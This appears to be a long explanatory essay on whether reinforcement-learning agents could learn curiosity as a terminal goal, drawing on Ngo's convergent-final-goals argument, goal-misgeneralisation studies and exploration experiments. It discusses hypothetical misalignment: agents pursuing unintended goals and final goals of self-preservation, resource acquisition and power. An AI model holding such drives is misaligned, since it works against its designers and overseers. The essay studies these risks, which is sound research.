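# Curiosity as a learned terminal drive in agents trained across many tasks

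## What do reward, goals and curiosity mean in this debate?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the result gets a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. Agents trained this way on many different tasks often learn to explore before choosing a course of action, because knowing their surroundings helps with most tasks. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, suspect that this useful habit could turn into a goal. The agent would then seek novelty or knowledge for its own sake, sometimes at the expense of its tasks, even though nobody rewarded it for being curious. How likely this is depends on what we mean by a few terms that people often confuse, especially "curiosity".

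### How training shapes a policy

At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. After each action, the agent receives a new observation and a reward from the environment. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return, J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ is a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less.

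Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, work as follows. The agent plays through many episodes. For each action a in a situation s, the algorithm compares the return R that followed with the return b that it would have expected there, and shifts the weights θ by

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action and α is a small step size. If things went better than expected, the action becomes more likely in that situation. It also becomes more likely in other situations that the network represents in a similar way, and so a lesson from one maze carries over to the next.

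Reward enters that formula as a multiplier that sets how far the weights move and in which direction. Nothing in the formula directly gives the policy the goal of obtaining reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, explained what follows from this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If a person presses a button to trigger an update whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin, the update strengthens what the network was doing at the time, such as spotting rubbish, steering towards it and gripping it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the robot has no special reason to end up wanting button presses. Similarly, nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to tidy in order to keep the walls blue. Selection for reward is equally selection for whatever reliably comes with reward, which on most tasks includes finding things out. Turner allows that some policies may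 come to care about reward itself, and the argument covers policy-gradient training, not every algorithm.

Experiments support at least the distinction between what the reward specifies and what the policy ends up pursuing. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of these agents on a second object, bringing the total to 108 agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, often both unfamiliar, and counted how often it reached each one first. The reward had never covered such choices, but they were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the agent's usual pick in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. The retrained agents still tended to favour the first object's shape or colour. "Goal" here means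 a stable pattern of choice, without implying that the network has desires. Most experiments in this area can test for goals in this sense.

### Ends, means and goals that go astray

A terminal goal is an outcome that an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one that it pursues only because it helps achieve something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Someone who sees only this choice cannot tell whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and wants to stay healthy. If she wants to stay healthy, a healthier ice cream would suit her more.

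Information has the same double character. Decision theorists measure its instrumental worth as the value of information, the expected gain, by the agent's other goals, from learning something before acting:

VOI = E over o of [max over a of E(U | a, o)] − max over a of E(U | a).

Here U is how good the outcome is, a is the action and o is what the agent might learn. Suppose a prize worth 100 lies behind one of two doors, with even odds. Opening a door blind is worth 50 on average and peeking first is worth 100, so the peek adds 50. Once the prize is gone, the peek adds nothing. An agent that treats knowledge as a means then stops peeking, whereas one that values knowledge for its own sake might still give up reward to peek.

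An agent that mistakes a means for an end can perform very badly. Marklund and colleagues built a toy world with three places: a common starting place with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a destination with a large reward M that sends the agent back to the start. If leaving the start takes a hundred steps on average, the full circuit earns roughly M/100 per step. If a faulty reward function assigns M/20 to the stepping stone, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. Their theorem is about reward functions that people write or infer wrongly, whereas a learned curiosity drive would put the same confusion inside the policy even if the reward function were correct.

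Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a policy, in new situations, competently pursues a goal that matched reward in training but was not the one its designers intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, and returns run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. The example shows that this failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

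*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case close to learned curiosity, in which the language model Gopher asked for information it didn't need. The prompt contained ten worked examples of sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks the user for each unknown and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Calling this a desire for knowledge would be a stretch, because the reply gave the model no new information. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering.

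When several goals fit the training record equally well, something other than reward must determine which one the agent learns. One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural-network training to find solutions that can be described briefly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with photographs of water birds and land birds. A network can classify the birds by anatomy, such as feathers and bills, or by background, since water birds usually have water behind them. The paper models training as a search for the rule with the lowest L + N · D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to account for the rule's mistakes. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per photograph, while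 the anatomy rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no extra bits. The background rule has the lower total below 5,000 photographs, and the anatomy rule has the lower total above that. In this model, training favors the shorter rule until there is enough evidence against it.

Some of the bias exists before training starts. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random weights for a network 100 million times and checked which function of seven yes-or-no inputs it computed each time. The probability of a function fell exponentially with the length of its description. Both groups studied networks that sort inputs into classes, so applying their results to the goals of agents is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

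Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from its own recent experience. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, compare this to a child who repeatedly plays hide-and-seek with the same friends. She remembers where they hid and occasionally checks a new place, because what she learns will help her catch more of them later. Although the child looks curious, Rentschler and Roberts say she does not explore out of intrinsic curiosity. Their agent's weights stay fixed during the new task, and it adapts using its memory of what it has just tried.

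### Three things that people call curiosity

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, distinguished three meanings of "curiosity" in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). People use the word for a set of behaviours useful for figuring out the world, for a drive that evolution gave humans to produce those behaviours, and for something humans value as an end, part of what makes life worth living.

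The maze mouse passes an unfamiliar side passage and turns in. This is exploratory behaviour, a term that covers any action that gathers information, whatever motivates it. The mouse may have worked out that the cheese could be there and that looking would take little effort. Or unfamiliar passages may simply attract it, even when a moment's planning would show the detour to be pointless. A mouse that could plan well might learn to override that attraction. Or seeing new passages may be one of the goals it plans for. In that case, a mouse that plans well and knows exactly where the cheese is will still give up some cheese to see the passage.

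Soares grants that a capable AI will need curious behaviours, but denies that anything follows about whether it will value curiosity as an end. That objection needs its own discussion. In the alignment argument, "curiosity drive" means a terminal goal of meeting novelty or gaining knowledge, like that of the last of the three mice. A pull towards unfamiliar things might develop into such a goal, or it might not.

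### What would a curious agent seek?

"Novelty or knowledge" is still vague. Engineers who wanted to build curiosity into machines had to define it exactly, and their formulas are the best available list of what a curious agent might seek. The formulas differ more than their shared name suggests.

The simplest exploration bonus is based on visit counts. It equals β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s and β sets the scale. The bonus shrinks with repeated visits, from β on the first to β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth. Exact counts are useless for camera images, which almost never repeat. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced them with a "pseudo-count" derived from a statistical model of what the agent has seen.

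Prediction-error methods reward an agent for surprise. The agent has a model that forecasts the next observation, and the reward grows with the forecast's error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) defines the reward as (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ(s′) is a numerical summary of what the agent sees next, φ̂(s′) is the forecast of that summary, and η is a scaling factor. A well-known problem is a television that shows random noise. No model can predict the noise, so the reward continues and the agent may watch the screen indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid this with a summary that keeps only what the agent can affect or what can affect the agent, and leaves out such things as leaves moving in the wind.

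Information gain measures a change of mind:

D_KL(after ‖ before) = Σ p_after(θ) · log₂ [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the agent's beliefs about how the world works (θ) before and after an observation. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, the first toss shows which and gives the agent one bit of information. Later tosses give it none. The agent also learns nothing from tossing a coin it already knows is fair, even though it can't predict the result, and the noisy television stops attracting it for the same reason. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment.

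Learning progress measures how quickly the agent is improving. If e(t) is its average prediction error on some activity at time t, the reward is proportional to e(t − τ) − e(t), the fall in error over the last period τ. The agent gets no reward for an activity that it has already mastered or can never master. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot with this motivation that was surrounded by toys. It first played with its own hand, which led it to a joystick. The joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push a ball that was out of the robot's reach. Random attempts to move the ball would have taken prohibitively long.

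Empowerment differs from the others because it concerns control. It is the maximum of I(A; S′ | s) over all the ways the agent might choose its action A in the current state s. Here I is the mutual information between the action and the next state S′, which measures how much one could tell about the action from seeing its result. On an open floor, four moves that lead to four different squares give two bits. In a dead end where three of the four moves hit a wall, they give one bit. An agent that seeks empowerment heads for places where its choices affect what happens next, whether or not it has anything left to learn there.

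*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine designed to show how much these measures can differ. The machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes an irreversible choice. It can learn at once whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark, or it can keep a display that responds to its button presses with digits and random colours, by a rule it already knows. An agent rewarded for surprise or empowerment earns the most by keeping the display, and so does one rewarded with a count bonus if the run is long enough. An agent rewarded for information gain earns the most by learning about the alarm, for any finite length of run. The example is artificial, but it shows that we can't predict whether a "curious" AI will investigate or play with the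 display without knowing which measure is used.

### A bonus in the code and a drive in the weights

All five formulas were originally designed for programmers to build into agents. Pathak and colleagues trace part of the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 to reward agents for encountering things that are hard to predict but still learnable. Their own 2017 agent received r = r_task + r_curiosity at every step, with the task reward mostly or always zero. It got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. on the curiosity term alone. That term is a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for novelty that somebody writes into training. A curiosity bonus has a known formula and usually a weight, which engineers can reduce during training. Caron and colleagues recommend a bonus that fades by itself, because one that persists may pull the policy away from the best way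 of doing the task.

The alignment argument concerns agents rewarded only for tasks, with no such bonus. The worry is that they develop a curiosity drive anyway because exploring repeatedly helped them earn reward. Such a drive would be an example of what the researcher Richard Ngo calls a convergent final goal, a terminal goal that is learned because it was useful, and so reinforced, in many environments. Evidence about bonuses only partly applies to these agents. If Turner is right about reward, even a bonus does not guarantee a drive, since a policy that collects novelty rewards in training need not value novelty afterwards. And an agent that explores without a bonus may be exploring only as a means to another goal, like the child playing hide-and-seek.

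A programmer can remove a curiosity bonus by deleting its term from the reward and training the agent again. A learned drive can't be removed this way because it has no separate term. Nobody chose its formula either, so it might resemble any of the five measures, a mixture of them, or something nobody has written down. The agent's designers could discover it only by observing the agent's choices or examining its network.

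## How does the argument for a learned curiosity drive run?

Ngo stated the argument most clearly in August 2022, in the first version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody can examine the goals of a system that doesn't exist yet, so Ngo reasoned from how training works. If pursuing a goal reliably brings reward, training is likely to produce that goal.

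Most goals stop bringing reward once the tasks vary. Liking red crosses helps an agent in a maze where red crosses earn reward, but not in one where blue circles do. Ngo listed three kinds of goal that would stay correlated with reward across many environments. The third was goals that are useful almost everywhere, such as curiosity and empowerment. He illustrated the point with XLand, a large set of simulated game worlds in which DeepMind's agents learned to experiment.

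Ngo suggested in two footnotes how this could happen. In one, he wrote that policies may come to value curiosity even though training rewards it only indirectly, through the tasks it helps them complete. In the other, he suggested that goals learned early may stay strong, as animals' evolved drives have. An animal can feel like exploring without knowing that exploring helped its ancestors survive. Similarly, a half-trained policy plans badly, so a crude liking for unfamiliar things might serve it better than trying to work out what is worth knowing. The liking would then already be in place by the time the policy could plan well. Ngo did not say in either footnote how often this would happen.

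### The argument in five steps

Ngo did not number his steps, but the reasoning breaks down into five claims:

1. Exploring raises reward on most training tasks.
2. Training reinforces whatever produces reward, including the tendency to explore.
3. A general liking for novelty is cheap for a network to represent.
4. The policy therefore learns to value novelty or knowledge as an end.
5. The policy then pursues this goal on scales far beyond those of its training.

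The "therefore" introduces a guess about what training would favour, not a deduction. The first three claims are equally consistent with an agent that explores only as a means to other goals.

Engineers can measure whether exploring raises an agent's returns. They could run the agent on each of its training tasks, first normally and then with its information-gathering moves blocked, and compare the returns. A large drop on most tasks would support the argument. The argument would fail at its first step for an agent whose tasks put everything it needs in front of it. One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argued that agents won't learn to explore if they can solve an environment without exploring, and made the same point about all such abilities. So whether exploring helps an agent may depend on the tasks that engineers choose.

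Human feedback complicates the measurement. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) lists curiosity among the values that users approve of in some contexts but not in others. A programmer may be glad that an AI assistant opened ten extra files to track down a bug, but annoyed if it did so to fix a spelling mistake. If raters consistently mark down unnecessary searching, training rewards knowing when to look more than a general liking for novelty.

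The policy-gradient formula roughly describes training as strengthening whatever produces reward, but exactly what gets strengthened is an open question. After an agent opens a side door and finds the prize, the update could strengthen opening that door, opening doors in general, checking unknown places when the prize is missing, or liking unknown places. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo (2021) stressed that the agent need not work out for itself that knowledge is useful. If agents with the goal of gaining knowledge perform better than agents without it, that is enough for the training algorithm to instil the goal.

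Ngo also noted that training algorithms rarely instil a behaviour that the agent never stumbles on, because they search locally, making small changes to the existing policy. His example was tampering with the reward signal, which is too difficult for most agents to discover by accident. Agents can easily stumble on exploration, since even an untrained agent that moves at random will see new places and sometimes benefit from them.

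To test whether reward is responsible, researchers could train two groups of agents on tasks that look alike but differ in whether exploring leads to more reward. If only the agents that gained reward by exploring came to explore a lot, that would support the claim. If both groups explored equally, the tendency must come from something else, such as the network's design. Language models need a further check because they learn from human writing before reinforcement learning. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that these models represent the goals of human writers and use them to imitate those writers. A chatbot that appears curious may have learned this from curious people, so researchers would have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

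The argument holds that following a liking for novelty is a simpler way to decide when to explore than calculating the value of information. The calculation takes planning, while the liking takes only some measure of how unfamiliar a thing is. Ngo added in 2023 that how much a value requires depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. Some agents may already have the necessary parts. Ngo and colleagues mention a simple car-racing experiment by Freeman and colleagues, in which networks trained only to earn reward also learned to predict the outcomes of their actions. A network that makes such predictions needs little more to register when they fail.

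Simplicity bias would then favour the liking, if it is the shorter solution. Ngo's argument doesn't estimate how long the solutions are, and he conceded in 2021 that researchers knew very little about how neural networks represent goals or which goals they learn most easily. The best evidence for a general liking would be a single novelty signal inside a network that drives exploration on many different tasks, so that switching it off reduces exploration on all of them. If researchers instead found a separate search routine for each type of task, such as one for mazes and another for computer files, there would be no general liking to turn into a goal.

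### Where a means could become an end

Most of the disagreement is about whether the policy would learn to value novelty as an end. Suppose that exploring raises the return by 0.2 on eight tasks out of ten and lowers it by 0.1 on the other two. Compared with a policy that never explores, one that always explores gains an average of (8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1)/10 = 0.14 per task, and one that explores only where it helps gains 0.16. Being selective therefore adds only 0.02. If the indiscriminate policy is easier to find, training may reach it first and then have only a weak signal with which to refine it.

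That signal might still be enough. It might also produce something in between. Ngo and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that training can reinforce a goal that doesn't match reward perfectly. A policy could learn the goal that matches best, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't match. The agent would then like novelty except in the two kinds of task where liking it had reduced its reward. In a third kind of task where exploring is wasteful, it would have no exception to stop it from exploring.

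PlaNet, an agent that plans explicitly, helps show where such a goal could be located. It has one learned model that predicts how the world will change and another that predicts reward. At each step it generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the most promising sequences. Other planning agents judge a situation by the total reward they expect to follow from it. If unfamiliar rooms often came shortly before reward in training, such an agent could learn to score unfamiliar rooms highly in general. It would then plan routes to them even when they led to no reward. Ngo and colleagues point out that a more accurate model of the world can make this kind of failure worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

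The paper also describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a similar result. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. The experiment shows that a trained policy can keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful. But the agent was trained in a toy environment with one kind of task, and a key is a far more concrete thing to pursue than knowledge.

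Ngo and colleagues define a policy's goals as the outcomes it favours when it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting where that behaviour will lead. They add in an endnote that "consistently", read strictly, requires the policy to pursue the outcome even when it serves no other purpose, so only terminal goals would qualify. This suggests a way to test whether an agent values seeing new things as an end. An experimenter could give the agent everything it needs to know for its task, then check whether it will give up a small amount of reward to look at something new. A curious agent might do this to look behind the two doors even after the prize was gone.

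An agent that gives something up once or twice to see something unfamiliar may be acting out of habit. It would be stronger evidence if an agent found a new way to reach something unfamiliar, such as saving up tokens to unlock a room, when its training had never rewarded that sequence of moves. If well-trained agents refused across many such tests, that would count heavily against the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would expect them to refuse. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they reject the idea that AIs would inevitably value novelty. Ngo's argument requires only that training produces the drive often enough, not that it does so inevitably.

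The last step of the argument applies the drive beyond the setting that produced it. Ngo and colleagues call a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. In the 2022 version, Ngo extended the desire for novelty to larger scales by assuming that training favours simple goals. To explain why simplicity might matter, the later version says that a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English", because the first has fewer restrictions. By the same reasoning, "find out new things" is simpler than "find out new things in this maze before time runs out".

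There is some evidence that training produces goals with fewer restrictions than it requires. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. Human goals have generalized further. Humans evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers. Neither case involves a drive for novelty, and the change from English to French is small compared with the change from a training environment to the whole world.

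Ngo himself has given a reason to doubt the last step of the argument. In a discussion of his 2020 essays on AI safety, he observed that someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure at least one arrives. Most people never consider this, because "get a coffee" has a meaning only within ordinary bounds. An AI's goals might have similar bounds. Researchers could look for them by placing agents in worlds much larger than those they trained in, with more time and more ways to act. The last step would gain support if an agent sought out novelty throughout the larger world, and lose support if it stopped at roughly the range it was used to or wandered incompetently.

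### How Ngo's argument changed

The 2020 essays dealt mainly with power. Ngo distinguished three ways AIs could end up with it: they might seek it as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or receive it without trying, for example because people handed it over. He noted that most of the debate had been about power as a means and that few people had looked closely at power as a final goal, his term for a terminal one. He saw a reason to take that possibility seriously in human history, where people took over the world without a centuries-long plan, as many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored a little further.

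The idea behind the argument's last step comes from the same essays. Ngo suggested that an agent frames its goals in the concepts it has, so its goals broaden as its concepts do. An agent that was always rewarded for accumulating resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible anywhere. He called any description of how this would happen speculative.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would all pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In 2021 Ngo objected that this concerns the goals an AI could have, whereas people build AIs by particular methods that produce only some of them. He borrowed a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that most possible ways to assemble a car leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer little from this about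 the cars people make. So Ngo asked which goals typical training environments would produce. He predicted that agents trained in rich enough environments on hard enough objectives would develop final goals of self-preservation, acquiring resources and knowledge, and gaining power. He called these convergent final goals.

One commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* warned that readers might take "convergent" to mean that the goal persists however long training continues, which is a separate claim and may be false. Ngo limited his list to goals that training could encourage. He left out self-improvement, for example, because an agent that cannot improve itself during training would not acquire self-improvement as a final goal.

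The 2022 paper added curiosity to the list by name, and Ngo returned to it in 2023 when replying to a reader of *Value systematization*. The reader found it more plausible that AIs would want power as a means, as political movements do. Ngo answered that such an AI must still have some terminal goals, and that these would probably relate to what training had rewarded. He expected them to include curiosity, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources, and said these were his convergent final goals. He added that curiosity is close to a final goal for many people.

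In the March 2025 update of their 2022 paper, Ngo and colleagues give three reasons why a policy might learn goals that conflict with what people want. Human raters may repeatedly make the same mistake, for example by rewarding convincing answers over true ones. The policy may fixate on the feedback mechanism, such as the score that a supervisor records. Or reward may correlate with some feature of the training tasks, such as acquiring resources, which many real-world tasks require. They don't mention curiosity in that passage or in the endnotes.

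The reasoning applies to knowledge as much as to resources, so the new example isn't a retraction. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues explain that resource acquisition is both a likely final goal and a common instrumental one because whatever helps on many training tasks will probably help after training too. But researchers could detect a curiosity drive more easily than a drive for resources. They can test for curiosity because an agent can run out of useful things to learn. Spare money or computing power nearly always has some later use, so it is much harder to tell an agent that values resources for their own sake from one that is saving for the future.

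## When does reward alone teach an agent to explore?

The argument for a learned curiosity drive starts from the claim that exploring raises reward on most training tasks. A simple case shows when that is true. An agent faces two levers. It knows that one of them pays 0.5 on every pull. It has never tried the other, which has a 0.4 chance of paying 1 every time and otherwise never pays anything. The first pull of the untried lever earns 0.4 on average, which is 0.1 less than the known lever. But if the untried lever turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every later pull, and if it turns out to be worthless, the agent goes back to the known one. Over T pulls, an agent that starts with the untried lever earns on average

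0.4 · T + 0.6 · 0.5 · (T − 1) = 0.7T − 0.3,

against 0.5T for an agent that never tries it. With a single pull left, exploring loses by 0.4 to 0.5. With two pulls it wins by 1.1 to 1.0, and with ten by 6.7 to 5.

Training on total payout alone should produce an agent that tries the second lever without any liking for novelty, as long as the agent gets more than one pull, the levers stay the same and the agent remembers what happened. The agent also has to act on what it remembers. Suppose that after testing the lever it picks the better of the two on a fraction q of the remaining pulls and the worse one on the rest. Each remaining pull then earns 0.2 + 0.5q on average, which beats the known lever only if q is above 0.6. An agent that picks correctly 70 per cent of the time needs four pulls instead of two before exploring increases its expected total payout. If it picks correctly only 50 per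 cent of the time, exploring lowers that total for any number of pulls.

### An agent that explored without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts, who made the comparison with hide-and-seek, tested such conditions by removing them one at a time. Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, retrained to estimate how much reward each available action would bring. It took the action with the highest estimate and received no curiosity bonus.

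One of their tasks was a bandit, a row of levers that each pay out with an unknown probability. This one had three levers. After each pull there was a 1-in-n chance that all the probabilities would change, so they stayed the same for n pulls on average. The other task, Frozen Lake, is a small grid with holes in the ice. The agent has to find the goal and earns more the sooner it gets there. Each lake stayed the same for n attempts on average. Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a player who already knows the right answer gets 1.

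With n at 30 and a memory of 1,024 tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads), the agent scored 0.704 on the bandit, while Thompson sampling, a classic exploration method, scored 0.614. Thompson sampling guesses each lever's payoff at random from the range that the evidence so far allows, then pulls the lever with the highest guess. It therefore sometimes pulls a lever it has little evidence about, because the guess for that lever happened to be the highest.

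| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| n = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| n = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| n = 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

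The score fell as the levers or lakes changed more often, and at n = 1 the agent did no better than random play on the bandit. The score also fell sharply when the agent's memory was too short. This happened at 32 tokens on the bandit, but on Frozen Lake the score had already dropped to 0.120 at 256 tokens, because each attempt there takes up more of the memory.

These scores measure the reward gained by exploring, which is different from how much the agent explores. If the levers change after every pull, an agent that kept trying different levers out of habit would also score about zero. Rentschler and Roberts did track the agent's movements on one lake. It gradually ranged further from the start, and later kept mostly to paths that led to the goal. In some trials it never found the goal, or spent its time walking into walls.

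Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear if training counted only the reward from the current episode, because an early pull would then get no credit for what it made possible later. By the lever arithmetic, such an agent should choose each pull as if it were the last. To their surprise, the agent kept exploring on the bandit and lost almost no reward (last row of the table). They suggest that the network's estimates vary with incidental details of the record in its memory, and that this variation acts like the random guesses in Thompson sampling. As this explanation predicts, the agent's choices varied widely at first and settled down as evidence came in. The researchers concede that they have no theory of the mechanism.

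This result complicates the argument's second step, that training reinforces exploring because exploring earns reward. In the bandit without long-term credit, training never rewarded a pull for the information it produced. If Rentschler and Roberts are right about the cause, the exploring was a by-product of how the network made its estimates. We therefore can't assume that reward reinforced exploring just because a trained agent explores. On Frozen Lake, where reaching the goal takes several steps in the right order, that kind of exploring helped less, and long-term credit made a clear difference.

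*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) introduces ReMax, a method that trains agents for the reward they can get when they have several attempts. This gives them a reason to explore, whereas an agent with only one attempt should take whatever action looks best. On Craftax, a large open-ended game world, agents trained with ReMax performed competitively with a standard method that gives agents a bonus reward for varied behaviour, even after the researchers had tuned that bonus.

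### How training can teach an agent not to explore

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on records of random play, so it saw what every lever did without having to choose to pull it. Many agents lack this advantage, and one that learns from its own choices may never find out what every lever does.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Early in training, the robot can neither find the ingredients nor cook. Finding them earns it nothing unless it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. If it happens to search the cupboards well but then ruins the meal, the low reward makes it less likely to search them next time.

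The effect can be severe even on very simple tasks. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) tested RL², a well-known form of meta-reinforcement learning that Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *RL²* (2016). An RL² agent keeps its memory across a block of several episodes and changes its weights only after the block ends. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this should lead to exploration because an agent trained for total reward over the block does best if it learns about its surroundings as early as possible.

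Norman and Clune gave RL² a bandit with one safe lever that always paid 0.5. The other levers paid zero on average, but the best of them could pay more than 0.5. In four out of five training runs, RL² learned to pull the safe lever every time and earned exactly 50 from 100 pulls, while Thompson sampling earned about 123. When they changed the safe lever to pay nothing, RL² explored well.

An untrained agent chooses levers almost at random even after it has seen which one is best, so its q, as defined in the earlier example, is too low. Exploring therefore reduces its reward, and training makes it explore less. The agent then stops seeing the good levers, so it never gets the practice that would raise q. More training doesn't help, because the agent has settled into a policy that no small change improves.

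Norman and Clune found the same problem in a maze with three visible objects. Each object had a 30 per cent chance of being a treasure worth 1 and was otherwise a trap worth −1, and the agent couldn't tell which by looking. Agents trained with RL² and another established method learned to spin on the spot and touch nothing, in all five runs of each method. A curiosity bonus barely helped. Agents trained with HyperX, which rewards visits to new places and gradually withdraws that reward, hardly moved in four of five runs.

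This is a problem for Ngo's suggestion that a crude liking for unfamiliar things might serve a half-trained policy well. Unfamiliar objects in the maze were bad on average, and trying them was worthwhile only for an agent that could remember the good ones and return to them. A half-trained policy did best by avoiding them, and training could turn that avoidance into something closer to an aversion to novelty. How a half-trained policy learns to treat unfamiliar things may therefore depend on how trying them affects its reward, on average, in its training tasks.

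Both groups avoided this problem by training exploration separately. Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, gives every training kitchen a label. One policy learns to cook using the label, which lets it memorise where the ingredients are. A penalty discourages it from relying on information it doesn't need for cooking. A separate policy then learns to recover the same information by exploring the kitchen. DREAM earned 90 per cent more reward than earlier methods on tasks that required careful exploration.

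In Norman and Clune's method, the exploring policy is rewarded only if the attempt after it beats the best result so far. The method earned about 128 on the bandit and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. They speculate that, with a well-chosen sequence of training tasks, such a policy could develop "intrinsic motivations such as an analogue of curiosity". They also warn that it would ignore bad outcomes during exploration, since these don't reduce its reward. A robot might, for example, try a dangerous recipe in someone's kitchen. If a learned curiosity drive appears anywhere, it seems likely to appear in a policy trained only to make useful discoveries, but designers have to create that policy on purpose.

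### From small tasks to whole worlds of them

XLand, the set of game worlds Ngo used as his example, is closer than a bandit to the rich, varied training he had in mind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes these worlds and their multiplayer games, which a program generates in huge numbers. DeepMind trained successive populations of agents, each learning from the best agent in the previous population, and then tested the agents on games kept out of training. They failed completely on only a small percentage of these games, which were also impossible for people.

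Broad competence on new games is only indirect evidence of exploration, since an agent might just have good general habits. AdA, a later DeepMind agent, is a better test because it played the same unfamiliar task repeatedly. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA's median score over 30 hand-written tasks rose with the number of attempts. On most of the tasks it improved at least as quickly as human players, especially over the first few attempts.

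AdA could have improved this way without ever giving up reward to learn. Norman and Clune point out that, according to its makers, AdA always tried to maximise its reward in the current attempt, not its total across all attempts. They suspect that it would struggle with tasks like the treasure maze, though they didn't test it. A chess player who tries to win every game will also get better without ever playing a game just to learn from it. In the two-lever example, by contrast, the agent has to accept a worse result now to do better on later pulls.

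### Language models that learn to look around

Language models start out knowing a great deal, and they can reread everything they have done in the current session, so they have the memory that exploration needs. Several groups have tried to teach them to use that memory to explore.

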